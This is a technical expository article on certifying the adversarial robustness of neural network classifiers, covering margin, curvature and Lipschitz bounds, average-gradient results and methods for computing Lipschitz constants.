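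*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) describes the same problem for defensive distillation. This early defense changed the temperature of the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A high temperature shrinks the gradients, but it also pushes all the probabilities towards equality, which narrows the gap an attacker has to overcome. As the temperature falls, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

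### A limit on the linearization error

Knowing the gradient at an input is useful if one also knows how far the function can depart from the straight line that the gradient predicts. Finlay and Oberman turn this into a certificate. They use the highest wrong output minus the correct one as the loss, which is simply −M. In terms of the margin, their linearization error ω(ε) is the largest amount by which M(x + v) can fall below its linear forecast M(x) + ∇M(x)·v, over all inputs x and all perturbations v of size up to ε. No perturbation smaller than ε can then change the prediction at x if

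M(x) ≥ ε ‖∇M(x)‖ + ω(ε),

with the gradient measured in the dual norm. The first term on the right is the most that the margin can lose according to the forecast, and the second is the most that the forecast can be wrong.

For the spike grid, ω(0.4) is at least 1, because at a flat point the forecast stays at 1/2 while the margin can fall to −1/2. The margin at the flat point itself is only 1/2, so the theorem correctly certifies nothing. The spikes do not show up in the average gradient, but ω accounts for them because it is a supremum over all inputs. The certificate replaces one uniform quantity, L, with another, ω. This helps because a network can be steep somewhere and still have a small ω if its slope changes slowly.

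Finlay and Oberman report both kinds of quantity for networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the L2 norm. An ordinary network had a mean gradient norm of 3.05 and a maximum of 122, 40 times the mean. Its ω(0.5) was 1.80. The outputs are probabilities, so the margin cannot exceed 1 and the theorem can't certify any image at that radius. For a network trained with a strong gradient penalty, the mean was 0.35, the maximum 1.33 and ω(0.5) 0.02. The average lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example was 0.50 for this network, compared with 0.30 from the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The best attacks needed an average perturbation of 0.81.

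These measured bounds are not certificates, however. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly except for the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman extrapolated it, along with L, from sampled inputs and perturbations. They acknowledge that the resulting bound fails on some test images. The theorem is sound, but underestimating either ω or L invalidates its conclusion.

### Certificates from curvature

For smooth networks, a bound on curvature provides a limit on the linearization error that can actually be proved. Let f be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of one rival, and suppose its gradient changes at a rate of at most κ everywhere. In other words, all eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, lie between −κ and κ. Taylor's theorem then gives

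f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖δ‖ − ½ κ ‖δ‖²

in the L2 norm. If g is the gradient norm at x, the gap stays positive for every perturbation shorter than

(√(g² + 2κ f(x)) − g) / κ.

With several rivals, the certificate is the smallest of these radii.

For the margin 1 − 10,000 x₂², the curvature bound is κ = 20,000 and the gradient at the data is zero. The formula gives √(2/20,000) = 0.01, the exact distance at which the margin reaches zero. The formula also shows what hidden spikes cost. To fall from a flat 1/2 to zero within 0.005, a function needs a curvature of at least 40,000 somewhere. (The cones themselves have sharp edges and so no finite κ at all.)

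A looser bound on κ gives a smaller certified radius. With a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 0.5, the radius is 0.78 for κ = 2, 0.098 for κ = 200 and 0.010 for κ = 20,000.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, get more out of the same assumption. They look for the point x′ on the decision boundary f = 0 that is nearest to x, and minimize

½ ‖x′ − x‖² + η f(x′)

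over all x′, for a fixed number η. On the boundary the second term vanishes, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary, and every η gives a valid lower bound. The difficulty is that f is not convex, and an optimizer might stop at a point that is not the true minimum. The squared distance has curvature 1 in every direction, though, and the other term can subtract at most |η|κ. For |η| up to 1/κ the sum is therefore convex and the minimum can be found reliably. The certificate comes from the best η in that range. If the minimizing point happens to lie on the boundary, it is the nearest boundary point, and the certificate is exact.

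Singla and Feizi also derive a formula for κ from the weights. It multiplies the norms of the layers, so the bound becomes loose as networks get deeper. Their results for fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how much this matters at an L2 radius of 0.5:

| Layers | Certified accuracy, ordinary training | Certified accuracy, curvature penalty | Clean accuracy, curvature penalty |
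|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.2% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 89.6% | 97.4% |

All three ordinary networks had a clean accuracy of about 98.4%. The zeros mean that the method could prove nothing, not that attacks would succeed. Adding κ to the training objective made the proofs possible and lowered clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. With stronger penalties, the certificate was exact for 44% of the test inputs on the two-layer network, 23% on the three-layer network and 20% on the four-layer network.

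A curvature bound that holds only in a region around the input is also enough, as long as the optimizer stays inside that region. In the ordinary two-layer network, local bounds raised certified accuracy from 54.2% to 58.1%. For deeper networks, the straightforward local version of the formula brought no significant improvement.

These certificates require smooth activations such as the sigmoid. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and its gradient changes only at the kinks, where second derivatives don't exist. Singla and Feizi extended the approach only to two-layer ReLU networks, using a quadratic lower bound on the score gap. The linearization error ω(ε) is still defined for ReLU networks of any depth, but it has no comparable formula.

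### Averaging local maxima

An average over the data can bound the share of vulnerable inputs if each term already accounts for the attacker's reach. The term to average is the local Lipschitz constant L_ε(x) of the margin, the largest slope within ε of x, instead of the slope at x itself. For any threshold m > 0,

vulnerable share ≤ P(M ≤ m) + ε E[L_ε] / m,

where an input counts as vulnerable if it is misclassified or if a perturbation of size at most ε can make it so.

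A perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by at most ε L_ε(x), so a vulnerable input must have M(x) ≤ ε L_ε(x). Such an input either has a margin of at most m, which the first term of the bound covers, or has L_ε(x) > m/ε. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds t by its mean divided by t, so the second case has probability at most ε E[L_ε]/m.

With ε = 0.1, E[L_ε] = 0.5 and m = 1, the second term is 0.1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.05. If 10% of inputs have a margin of 1 or less, at most 15% are vulnerable. The bound does not show which inputs are vulnerable, so it cannot support a claim about any given input.

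On the spike grid with ε = 0.4, every ball reaches a spike, so E[L_ε] = 100 and the bound exceeds 1. At ε = 0.1, only 0.07% of the cube is close enough for the ball to reach a spike, and E[L_ε] is 0.069. With m = 0.49, the bound then gives a vulnerable share of at most 1.4% of inputs, and the true share is 0.04%. The average gradient norm S_1 is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² at both values of ε.

For two classes, a uniform curvature bound κ connects this result to the ordinary average gradient norm S_1. Within a distance ε, the gradient norm can grow by at most κε, so E[L_ε] ≤ S_1 + κε. With S_1 = 0.3, κ = 2 and ε = 0.1, this gives the 0.5 used above. The average gradient norm therefore helps to bound the vulnerable share if curvature is also uniformly bounded.

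Averaging L_ε discards information and can make the resulting bound useless. In the one-variable example from the first section, with ε = 0.1, the local constant is 200 for 21% of the inputs and zero for the rest. Its mean is 42, which gives a useless bound. Counting the inputs with M(x) ≤ ε L_ε(x) instead gives 21%, close to the true share of 20%. A valid upper bound on L_ε(x) for each test input is enough to do this count, and it also provides individual certificates. Finding the largest gradient in a sample of points from each ball is much easier, but it gives a lower bound on L_ε(x), and the inequality requires an upper bound.

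## Proofs: what average gradients do establish

An average gradient norm determines how fast the mean loss rises under small attacks, but it cannot certify any single input. Together with a curvature bound, it gives an upper bound on the mean loss under attacks of a stated radius. A large average is also better evidence of fragility than a large Lipschitz constant, though it can still be misleading.

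### The mean loss under attack

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x with its correct label, and let δ(x) be the perturbation, of size at most ε, that an attacker chooses for x. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove that if the loss gradient has an average dual norm of S_1, then

E[ℓ(x + δ(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(x)] + ε S_1 + O(ε²).

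The proof Taylor-expands the loss at each input. The loss changes by ∇ℓ(x)·δ(x) plus a remainder, and the dot product is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ by the definition of the dual norm. Averaging over the data replaces ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ with its mean, S_1.

The O(ε²) term is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as ε² once ε is small enough. The lemma doesn't give its size, and no assumption stated in the proof would limit it. Measurements on data can therefore verify only the gradient term of the average-case guarantee, which Finlay and colleagues call verifiable. On the previous section's spike grid, with logistic loss and ε = 0.4, the gradient term ε S_1 is less than 10⁻¹², while the mean loss rises by 0.5.

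A curvature bound fills the gap. Suppose that along any straight line the slope of the loss grows at a rate of at most κ, with distance measured in the attack norm. The remainder is then at most ½κε², and even the worst perturbation of every input gives

E[max ℓ(x + δ)] ≤ E[ℓ(x)] + ε S_1 + ½ κ ε².

For example, with an average gradient of 2, ε = 0.1 and κ = 10, the gradient term is 0.2 and the curvature term is 0.05, so the mean loss rises by at most 0.25. At ε = 0.4 the two terms are equal, and beyond that the curvature term is larger.

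There is also a lower bound. Finlay and colleagues show that a single step in the steepest direction already raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, up to terms of order ε². If the slope also falls at a rate of at most κ, the mean loss in the example rises by at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. (For the same reason, training on inputs perturbed by one such step amounts, to first order, to adding ε S_1 to the training loss.)

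The value of κ depends on the attack norm. For L2 attacks it is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. An L∞ perturbation that changes all d coordinates by ε has L2 length ε√d, so the same Hessian can produce a remainder up to d times larger, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

The curvature term also reveals when the loss gradient is small only because the scores were scaled up. If the margin has a constant slope g, the curvature of the two-class cross-entropy loss reaches g²/4 at the decision boundary. Multiplying the scores by 5 can make the average loss gradient very small, but it multiplies this curvature by 25.

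ReLU networks have no finite κ, because their slope jumps at the kinks. The remainder is still of order ε² if the data have a bounded density, because the fraction of inputs within ε of a kink is at most proportional to ε, and so is the loss that a kink can add for each of those inputs. But the constant depends on the number and sharpness of the kinks near the data, neither of which appears in S_1.

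### From mean loss to error rate

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. When the model makes a mistake, some other class has at least as much probability, so the correct class has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.693. If the clean mean loss in the example is 0.05, the mean loss under attack is at most 0.30. By Markov's inequality, the attacker can then cause errors on at most 0.30/0.693, or about 43%, of inputs.

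This bound is exact only if, under attack, 43% of inputs have a loss of exactly ln 2 and the rest have a loss of zero. Many misclassified inputs have a loss above ln 2, so the true error rate is usually lower. Reducing the bound to 10% requires a mean loss of at most 0.069 under attack. The attack can then raise the mean loss by only 0.019, which reduces the radius from 0.1 to about 0.009.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, apply the same expansion to individual images. They estimate the distance to an error as

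(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the model gets the image wrong. They note that ℓ₀ is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes. For a guarantee, however, one has to use the smallest loss that any error can have, which is ln 2. For an image with a loss of 0.05 and a gradient of 2, the estimate is 1.13 with ln 10 but only 0.32 with ln 2.

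The estimate assumes a one-step attack and ignores curvature, so even 0.32 is not a certified radius. For κ = 10, replacing the score gap with ln 2 − ℓ(x) in the previous section's curvature formula gives a certified radius of 0.21.

### Attackers with a shared budget

So far the attacker could move every input by up to ε. Suppose instead that there is one budget for the whole data distribution, so the attacker can move some inputs a long way and leave others alone. The Wasserstein distance of order p measures the size of such a change. It is the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the displacement, for the cheapest way of turning one distribution into the other. The attacker can therefore choose any displacements δ(x) with

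(E‖δ(x)‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε.

Training a model to minimize the worst-case mean loss within this budget is a form of distributionally robust optimization. At p = ∞, the budget again limits each input separately.

Hölder's inequality gives the first-order effect on the mean loss:

E[∇ℓ(x)·δ(x)] ≤ E[‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ‖δ(x)‖] ≤ ε S_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The attacker reaches this limit by moving each input in the direction that increases the loss fastest, by a distance proportional to ‖∇ℓ(x)‖^(q−1). In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) show that for a broad class of losses, training against such an attacker is asymptotically equivalent to adding ε S_q to the training loss.

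Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that S_q is the exact rate at which the worst mean loss starts to rise, for p strictly between 1 and infinity. The loss must have a continuous gradient that doesn't grow too fast. Their theorem also requires the gradient's norm to be strictly convex, which holds for the L2 norm but not for the L1 norm that goes with L∞ attacks. They find that re-optimizing the model's parameters against the attacker doesn't lower the rise to first order. (If several settings of the parameters minimize the clean loss, the one with the smallest S_q counts.)

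Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at 99 inputs and a slope of 100 at one input, is nowhere steeper, and keeps these slopes for some distance. With ε = 0.01, the three kinds of budget give very different results:

| What ε limits | Order p | Rise in mean loss, to first order | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of every input | ∞ | ε S_1 | 0.02 |
| Root mean square displacement | 2 | ε S_2 | 0.10 |
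| Mean displacement | 1 | at most ε L | 1.0 |

With p = 2, the attacker moves the steep input by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.001. With p = 1, the attacker does best to use the whole budget on the steep input, moving it by 1, a hundred times the nominal ε.

With a budget of order p = 1, the Lipschitz constant matters again because the attacker can move a few inputs very far. However small ε is, the attacker can move a share ε/r of the data by a distance r. Suppose the loss is flat around every input but rises by 1 at a distance of 0.5. The attacker can then move a share 2ε of the data that far, which raises the mean loss by 2ε even though the gradient is zero at every input. With p = 2, the share is only 4ε², which is negligible compared with ε when ε is small.

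In general, ε L is only an upper bound for p = 1, but Gao and colleagues prove that it is exact at every ε for linear classifiers with logistic or hinge loss. These losses approach their maximum slope far on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attacker does best by moving a tiny share of the inputs there.

For p = 2, a guarantee at a fixed radius again requires a curvature bound. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives an upper bound for budgets of any whole-number order p. The bound combines average norms of the first p − 1 derivatives of the loss with a term containing the Lipschitz constant of the (p − 1)th derivative. For p = 1, only the Lipschitz constant of the loss remains. For p = 2, the rise is at most ε S_2 + ½κε², which has the same form as the bound for per-input attacks. *Finite-Sample Guarantees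 for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) likewise assumes Lipschitz gradients when it links the order-2 budget to a gradient penalty.

More terms in the expansion cannot replace such a uniform bound. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, extends the result of Bartl and colleagues with an explicit second-order formula. In the simplest case, with p = 2, the L2 norm and a smooth loss with gradient g and Hessian H, the coefficient of ε² is

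½ E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²].

Inputs with zero gradient contribute nothing to this coefficient, however close they are to a spike.

### Large gradients as evidence of fragility

Dohmatob and Bietti share Dohmatob's view that a large L is uninformative. They argue that a large S_2 means an adversary can, on average, change the output drastically with a small perturbation.

One lemma in their appendix overstates the link. According to the lemma, the mean change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation tends to S_2 as the perturbation shrinks. The limit is S_1 by their own more general result, described in the previous section.

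The difference matters because a few very steep inputs can make S_2 large. In the first section's one-variable example with a steep stretch of length 0.0001, S_2 is 200, but the gradient is zero for 99.99% of inputs. Dohmatob's objection that L may reflect a set too small to matter also applies to S_2, though less strongly.

If L is also known, one can bound from below the share of inputs with a gradient norm of at least S_2/2. Inputs below that threshold contribute at most a quarter of the mean square S_2², so the rest must contribute at least three quarters. Each of these has a squared gradient norm of at most L², so their share is at least ¾(S_2/L)². This is 19% if L is twice S_2 but only 0.0075% if L is 100 times S_2. The true share can be much higher. In Dohmatob and Bietti's Gaussian example with a rank-one matrix, 62% of inputs have a gradient norm above S_2/2, even though L is √d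 times S_2.

Robustness in classification also depends on the margin. A linear score with slope 10 and margins of 100 is safe up to a distance of 10, while one with slope 1 and margins of 0.1 is safe only up to 0.1. Dohmatob and Bietti study regression, where a large change in the output is itself harmful and the target fixes the output's scale, whereas classification scores have no fixed scale.

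A large loss gradient at a correctly classified input shows that the boundary is near, as far as the linear forecast holds, whereas a small one may only reflect high confidence. With two classes, the forecast distance to the boundary is M/‖∇M‖, and the loss gradient has norm ‖∇M‖/(1 + e^M). Their product, M/(1 + e^M), never exceeds 0.279, so a correctly classified input with a loss gradient of norm 2 has a forecast distance of at most 0.14, whatever the scale of the scores. An average over the data may also include inputs that the model already misclassifies, which need no attack.

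### Why a varying score needs some slope

No useful classifier can have a constant score, and on many distributions a score that varies must have some average slope. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise. For standard Gaussian data it states that

Var(h) ≤ S_2²,

and for data spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, with gradients taken along the sphere, that Var(h) ≤ S_2²/(d − 1).

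A score with variance 1 on Gaussian data must therefore have an S_2 of at least 1. The first coordinate of the input is such a score and attains this minimum, yet a perturbation of length 0.67 can reverse its sign for half of all inputs. That length is about 1.2% of the length of a typical input, which is 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

The spike grid is consistent with the inequality because all its inputs belong to one class and its score has almost no variance. With two balanced classes, S_2 would have a positive minimum, but adding narrow spikes would hardly raise S_2, so a value near the minimum doesn't prove robustness. If the data lie in separate pieces, there may be no positive minimum, as in the earlier example with a gap in the data.

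A low seminorm can also mean that the model has learned little. Dohmatob and Bietti train networks with m quadratic neurons to fit a quadratic target xᵀBx, up to a constant, using unlimited noiseless Gaussian data. They divide the test error by the error of always predicting zero, and S_2² by the target's S_2². As m and d grow in proportion, the two ratios add up to 1. If all eigenvalues of B are equal and m = d/2, both ratios are 0.5, and the network is smoother than the target only because it has learned just half of it.

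A high seminorm can come from the random initial weights. Dohmatob and Bietti also study neural tangent models, which replace a network by its first-order approximation in the weights around their random initial values. Including the initial network's output leaves the expected test error unchanged in the limit, but adds that network's S_2² to the model's. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different average slopes because of their initialization.

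### Memorizing noisy labels

Noise in the training labels can force a much larger slope. Dohmatob considers n training inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, with labels that the inputs don't fully determine, so even the best possible predictor has a positive test error. A model counts as memorizing the data if its training error is at most half that test error.

The linear case shows where the slope comes from. Random unit vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so if n is well below d, the smallest weight vector that fits labels of ±1 is roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its length, which is the slope, is about √n. With 10,000 examples, the slope is about 100. A training input with a score of 1 is then only 0.01 from the decision boundary, while two training inputs are typically about 1.4 apart.

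Dohmatob proves similar bounds for two kinds of two-layer network. In random-features models, the hidden weights keep their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. The neural tangent models here linearize the network in its hidden weights. The results hold with probability tending to 1 as the sizes grow, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

| Model that memorizes | Assumed sizes | Lower bound on S_2 |
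|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide, either kind | n below d by a fixed factor | √n |
| Random features, k neurons | k proportional to d | √n |
| Neural tangent, k neurons | k proportional to d and at most of order n | √(n/k) |

The proof combines generalization theory with the Poincaré inequality. The model is a weighted sum of features, v·Φ(x). Memorizing noise creates a gap between training and test error, and with n examples and features of size about 1, this gap is at most of order ‖v‖/√n. So ‖v‖ must be at least of order √n. If the features vary enough in every direction, the output has variance at least of order ‖v‖²/d, and the Poincaré inequality then implies that S_2 is at least of order ‖v‖. For neural tangent features with k neurons, the guaranteed variance is k times smaller, so the lower bound on S_2 is of order √(n/k).

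In Dohmatob's experiments with neural tangent models, d was 50, k was 40 and n went up to about 3,000. S_2 grew as predicted, apart from some peaks. The highest peak was at n = kd = 2,000, the number of trainable weights, where the test error also peaked. A penalty on large weights removed the peaks.

These laws cover only functions built from the model's kernel at the training inputs, which include the solutions of ordinary and penalized least squares. Memorization forces a large average gradient in Dohmatob's linearized models, but not in neural networks generally. On the unit sphere, a single ReLU neuron with a bias can produce a bump around one training input and zero elsewhere. A network with n such neurons fits any n labels exactly, and narrowing the bumps brings S_2 arbitrarily close to zero if d is greater than 3. In high dimension, almost every new input is also too far from the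 bumps for an attacker with a small budget to reach them. Dohmatob's paper leaves fully trained networks to future work.

There is a more general law for the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. The result covers any model that depends smoothly on its parameters and has weights of polynomial size. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its mean on nearly all inputs. The law applies to models that fit the data below the noise level, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the bound as

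L ≥ order of √(nd/P),

where P is the number of parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so with 10 million parameters the square root is about 4. This is only an order of magnitude, because it omits the constants and real images need not satisfy the assumptions.

The two sets of laws agree where they overlap. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd weights, so √(nd/P) becomes √(n/k), as in the neural tangent case. A random-features model trains only k weights, and with k proportional to d the formula gives √n. Since L is at least S_2, Dohmatob's lower bounds on S_2 also hold for L. Bubeck and Sellke's bound on L implies nothing about S_2, because L can be huge while S_2 is tiny, as in the network of narrow bumps.

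A lower bound on L cannot show that large networks are robust either. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that the law's bound tends to zero as the number of parameters grows, but L itself need not. They prove that, under their scaling of the initial weights, L is of order √d for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, whatever the width. These networks are untrained, so the result doesn't show how training changes L.

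Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. For arbitrary input distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a weaker bound of order √(n/P), which does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports an extension by Das and colleagues from squared loss to Bregman divergences, a family that includes common classification losses. It also reports a bound of order n^(1/d) for general bounded distributions. This bound is weak for images, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.004 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

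## Computed bounds: finding a Lipschitz constant for a trained network

The margin certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which ordinary training does not provide. A valid bound is easy to compute from the weights, but for deep networks the easy bounds are far too large to certify anything useful. Tighter bounds take much more computation. A bug, an unfinished calculation or rounding can also make software return a number below L, which invalidates the certificates.

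### Multiplying the layer norms

If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor a and the next by at most b, together they stretch them by at most ab. The L2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and the constant of ReLU is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extended this calculation to any function that software can differentiate automatically, and named the method AutoLip.

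The product is a valid bound only if it includes every factor. Batch normalization multiplies each weight matrix by a diagonal scaling matrix, and Finlay and colleagues found that three of four earlier implementations of penalties on layer norms omitted this scaling. Overestimating a factor keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Scaman and Virmaux took the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid activation to be 1, while Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/4. With ten sigmoid layers, this difference alone makes the product about a million times larger than necessary.

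Even with the right factors, the product can be loose. In the earlier example of |x| written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product is 2 although L is 1. The first layer turns a change of δ in x into the pair (δ, −δ), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction the second layer amplifies most. The ReLUs between the layers can block either coordinate but can't turn one direction into the other.

Deep networks have such a mismatch at every activation layer. The product equals L only if each activation layer maps the direction that one matrix amplifies most onto the direction that the next amplifies most. Scaman and Virmaux analyse wide layers in which these directions are random and one singular value dominates each matrix. The product then overestimates L by a factor of at least about π per activation layer. The total factor is at least about 97 for five weight layers and about 2.5 × 10¹⁶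 for a plain chain of 34. Trained layers are not random, so these figures only illustrate how fast the error can grow.

Finlay and colleagues compared the product with sampled gradients on image classifiers with 9 to 34 layers. The products ranged from 10¹² to 10²³. The paper's text gives the sampled maxima as below 10, but its tables list 11.67 and 13.70 for two undefended networks. A sampled maximum is only a lower bound on L, so L could lie anywhere between it and the product. For an input with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be 0.71 with L = 10 and 7 × 10⁻¹² with L = 10¹², which is far less than one brightness step in one pixel.

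Finlay and colleagues argue that the sampled value must be fairly accurate because the guarantees computed from it are meaningful. This is weak evidence, since an underestimate of L also produces large, plausible-looking radii. Theory doesn't settle whether the value is accurate either. For wide random networks with k hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove an upper bound containing a factor of (3√2)^k, about 1.9 million for ten layers, and a lower bound without that factor.

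### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which neurons are active. With one hidden layer and weight matrices M₁ and M₂, the matrix of derivatives is M₂DM₁, where D is diagonal with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. L is the largest norm of M₂DM₁ over all the activity patterns that some input produces. With n hidden neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns.

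Scaman and Virmaux prove that deciding whether L is below a given number is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two weight layers, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem could also be used to quickly minimize concave quadratic functions over a cube, which was already known to be hard.

Although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, small networks are still manageable. When inputs have at most about five coordinates, Scaman and Virmaux can search a grid for the steepest point. When a hidden layer has up to 20 neurons, they can try every on/off pattern of that layer. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns, but 512 neurons have about 10¹⁵⁴, which is too many to try.

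### Global bounds tighter than the product

Scaman and Virmaux's second method, SeqLip, treats each ReLU as a gate with a setting between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). It splits the network into pairs of consecutive weight layers, finds the gate settings that give each pair the largest norm, and multiplies these norms. For |x| with gate settings s₁ and s₂, the slope is s₁ − s₂, whose absolute value is at most 1, so SeqLip gives the exact constant.

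SeqLip loses accuracy when the gates depend on each other. A network can also compute x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its slope is s₁ + s₂, and SeqLip allows both gates to be open, so its bound is 2, the same as the layer product. The true slope is 1, because no input opens both gates at once.

For large layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the best gate settings by gradient ascent. The search may miss the maximum and return a number that is too small. Its error was at most 1% wherever they could compute the exact optimum, but they have no proof for larger layers, so the result is an estimate and cannot support a certificate.

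LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by turning the search into a convex one. It relies on a simple property of ReLU: if the input of a ReLU changes by z, its output changes by some u between 0 and z, so u(z − u) ≥ 0. In the network for |x|, a change of a in x changes the two outputs by u and v, with u(a − u) ≥ 0 and v(−a − v) ≥ 0. Multiplying out confirms that

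(u + v)² = a² − (u − v − a)² − 2[u(a − u) + v(−a − v)].

Nothing subtracted from a² on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |a|, which proves L ≤ 1.

LipSDP searches for such a proof automatically. It gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight (2 for both neurons here) and finds the weights that prove the smallest bound. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint is that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. The resulting bound is never worse than the layer product. However, for x written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the bound is still 2, because u = a and v = −a satisfy both inequalities even though those values can't occur together.

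The main drawback of LipSDP is the size of its matrix, which has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. A network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 512 neurons needs 7,168 rows, and the running time of general-purpose solvers grows at least as fast as the cube of that number. Using a single weight per layer, or splitting the network into blocks and multiplying their bounds, reduces the computation but makes the bound looser.

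### Bounds around a single input

A certificate for one input needs a bound only over the ball of radius ε around it, where many ReLUs never switch. Linear relaxation first computes a range from l to u for the value entering each neuron as the input moves through the ball. If the range excludes zero, the neuron is active throughout the ball or inactive throughout it, so its ReLU is exactly linear there. Otherwise the neuron is called unstable, and the method encloses its ReLU between two lines. The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

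Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear lower bound on the gap between the top score and each rival. The smallest value of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula, and if it is positive for every rival, no input in the ball changes the prediction. The same ranges also give a bound on the local Lipschitz constant, because only the gates of unstable neurons can vary. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) mentions two methods of this kind, Fast-Lip and RecurJac, which bound the matrix of derivatives layer by layer.

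When x is written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both neurons are stable in a ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, and the bound is exactly 1. In a ball of the same radius around x = 0.1, both are unstable, and the bound is 2 again. The value entering the first neuron there ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, and the upper line lies up to 0.24 above the ReLU.

Exact methods remove this error by splitting cases. Branch and bound treats an unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and splits on other neurons in the same way until every case has a definite answer. Mixed-integer programming does much the same by giving each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. Either may need up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons, which limits the size of the networks they can handle. Han and Kim report that a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues, which combines derivative bounds with branch and bound, comes close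 to the tightness of mixed-integer programming on somewhat larger networks.

A complete verifier checks whether a given radius is safe instead of computing a slope. Brau and colleagues point out that it can still be used to find a certified radius by repeatedly halving the search interval. Ten runs locate the largest safe radius to within a thousandth of the starting interval, though each run may be very slow.

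Han and Kim reduce the number of unstable neurons by replacing the ReLUs that contribute most to the relaxation error with linear functions and retraining the network. They apply this to image classifiers with up to 17 million parameters and report that it lowers the local L∞ constant to a level comparable to that of networks trained for certification. Such a replacement can raise the exact local constant, although they state a lemma that it never raises the local constant if the new slope is at most 1. For example, replacing ReLU(−x) with −x turns ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1, into ReLU(x) + x, whose slope reaches 2. The bound from linear relaxation around zero is 2 both before and after this replacement.

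### Local and global bounds compared

A local bound is not always better. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compared a global bound from layer norms with DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method, on five fully connected ReLU networks. The table gives their certified accuracy before any allowance for rounding. The two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes.

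| Data set | Clean accuracy | Global bound | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 79.5% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.6% | 71.3% | 54.5% |

The training objective of these networks rewarded a small global bound, which favours the global method. But the linear relaxation had an easier task, because it had to cover only an L∞ box that fits inside the L2 ball. The results therefore don't show how the methods would compare on ordinary networks, where layer products can be extremely large.

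The global method was also much faster. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, after a one-off calculation of the layer norms that took 5 to 91 seconds per network. The relaxation took 104 to 631 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, because it starts afresh for every input.

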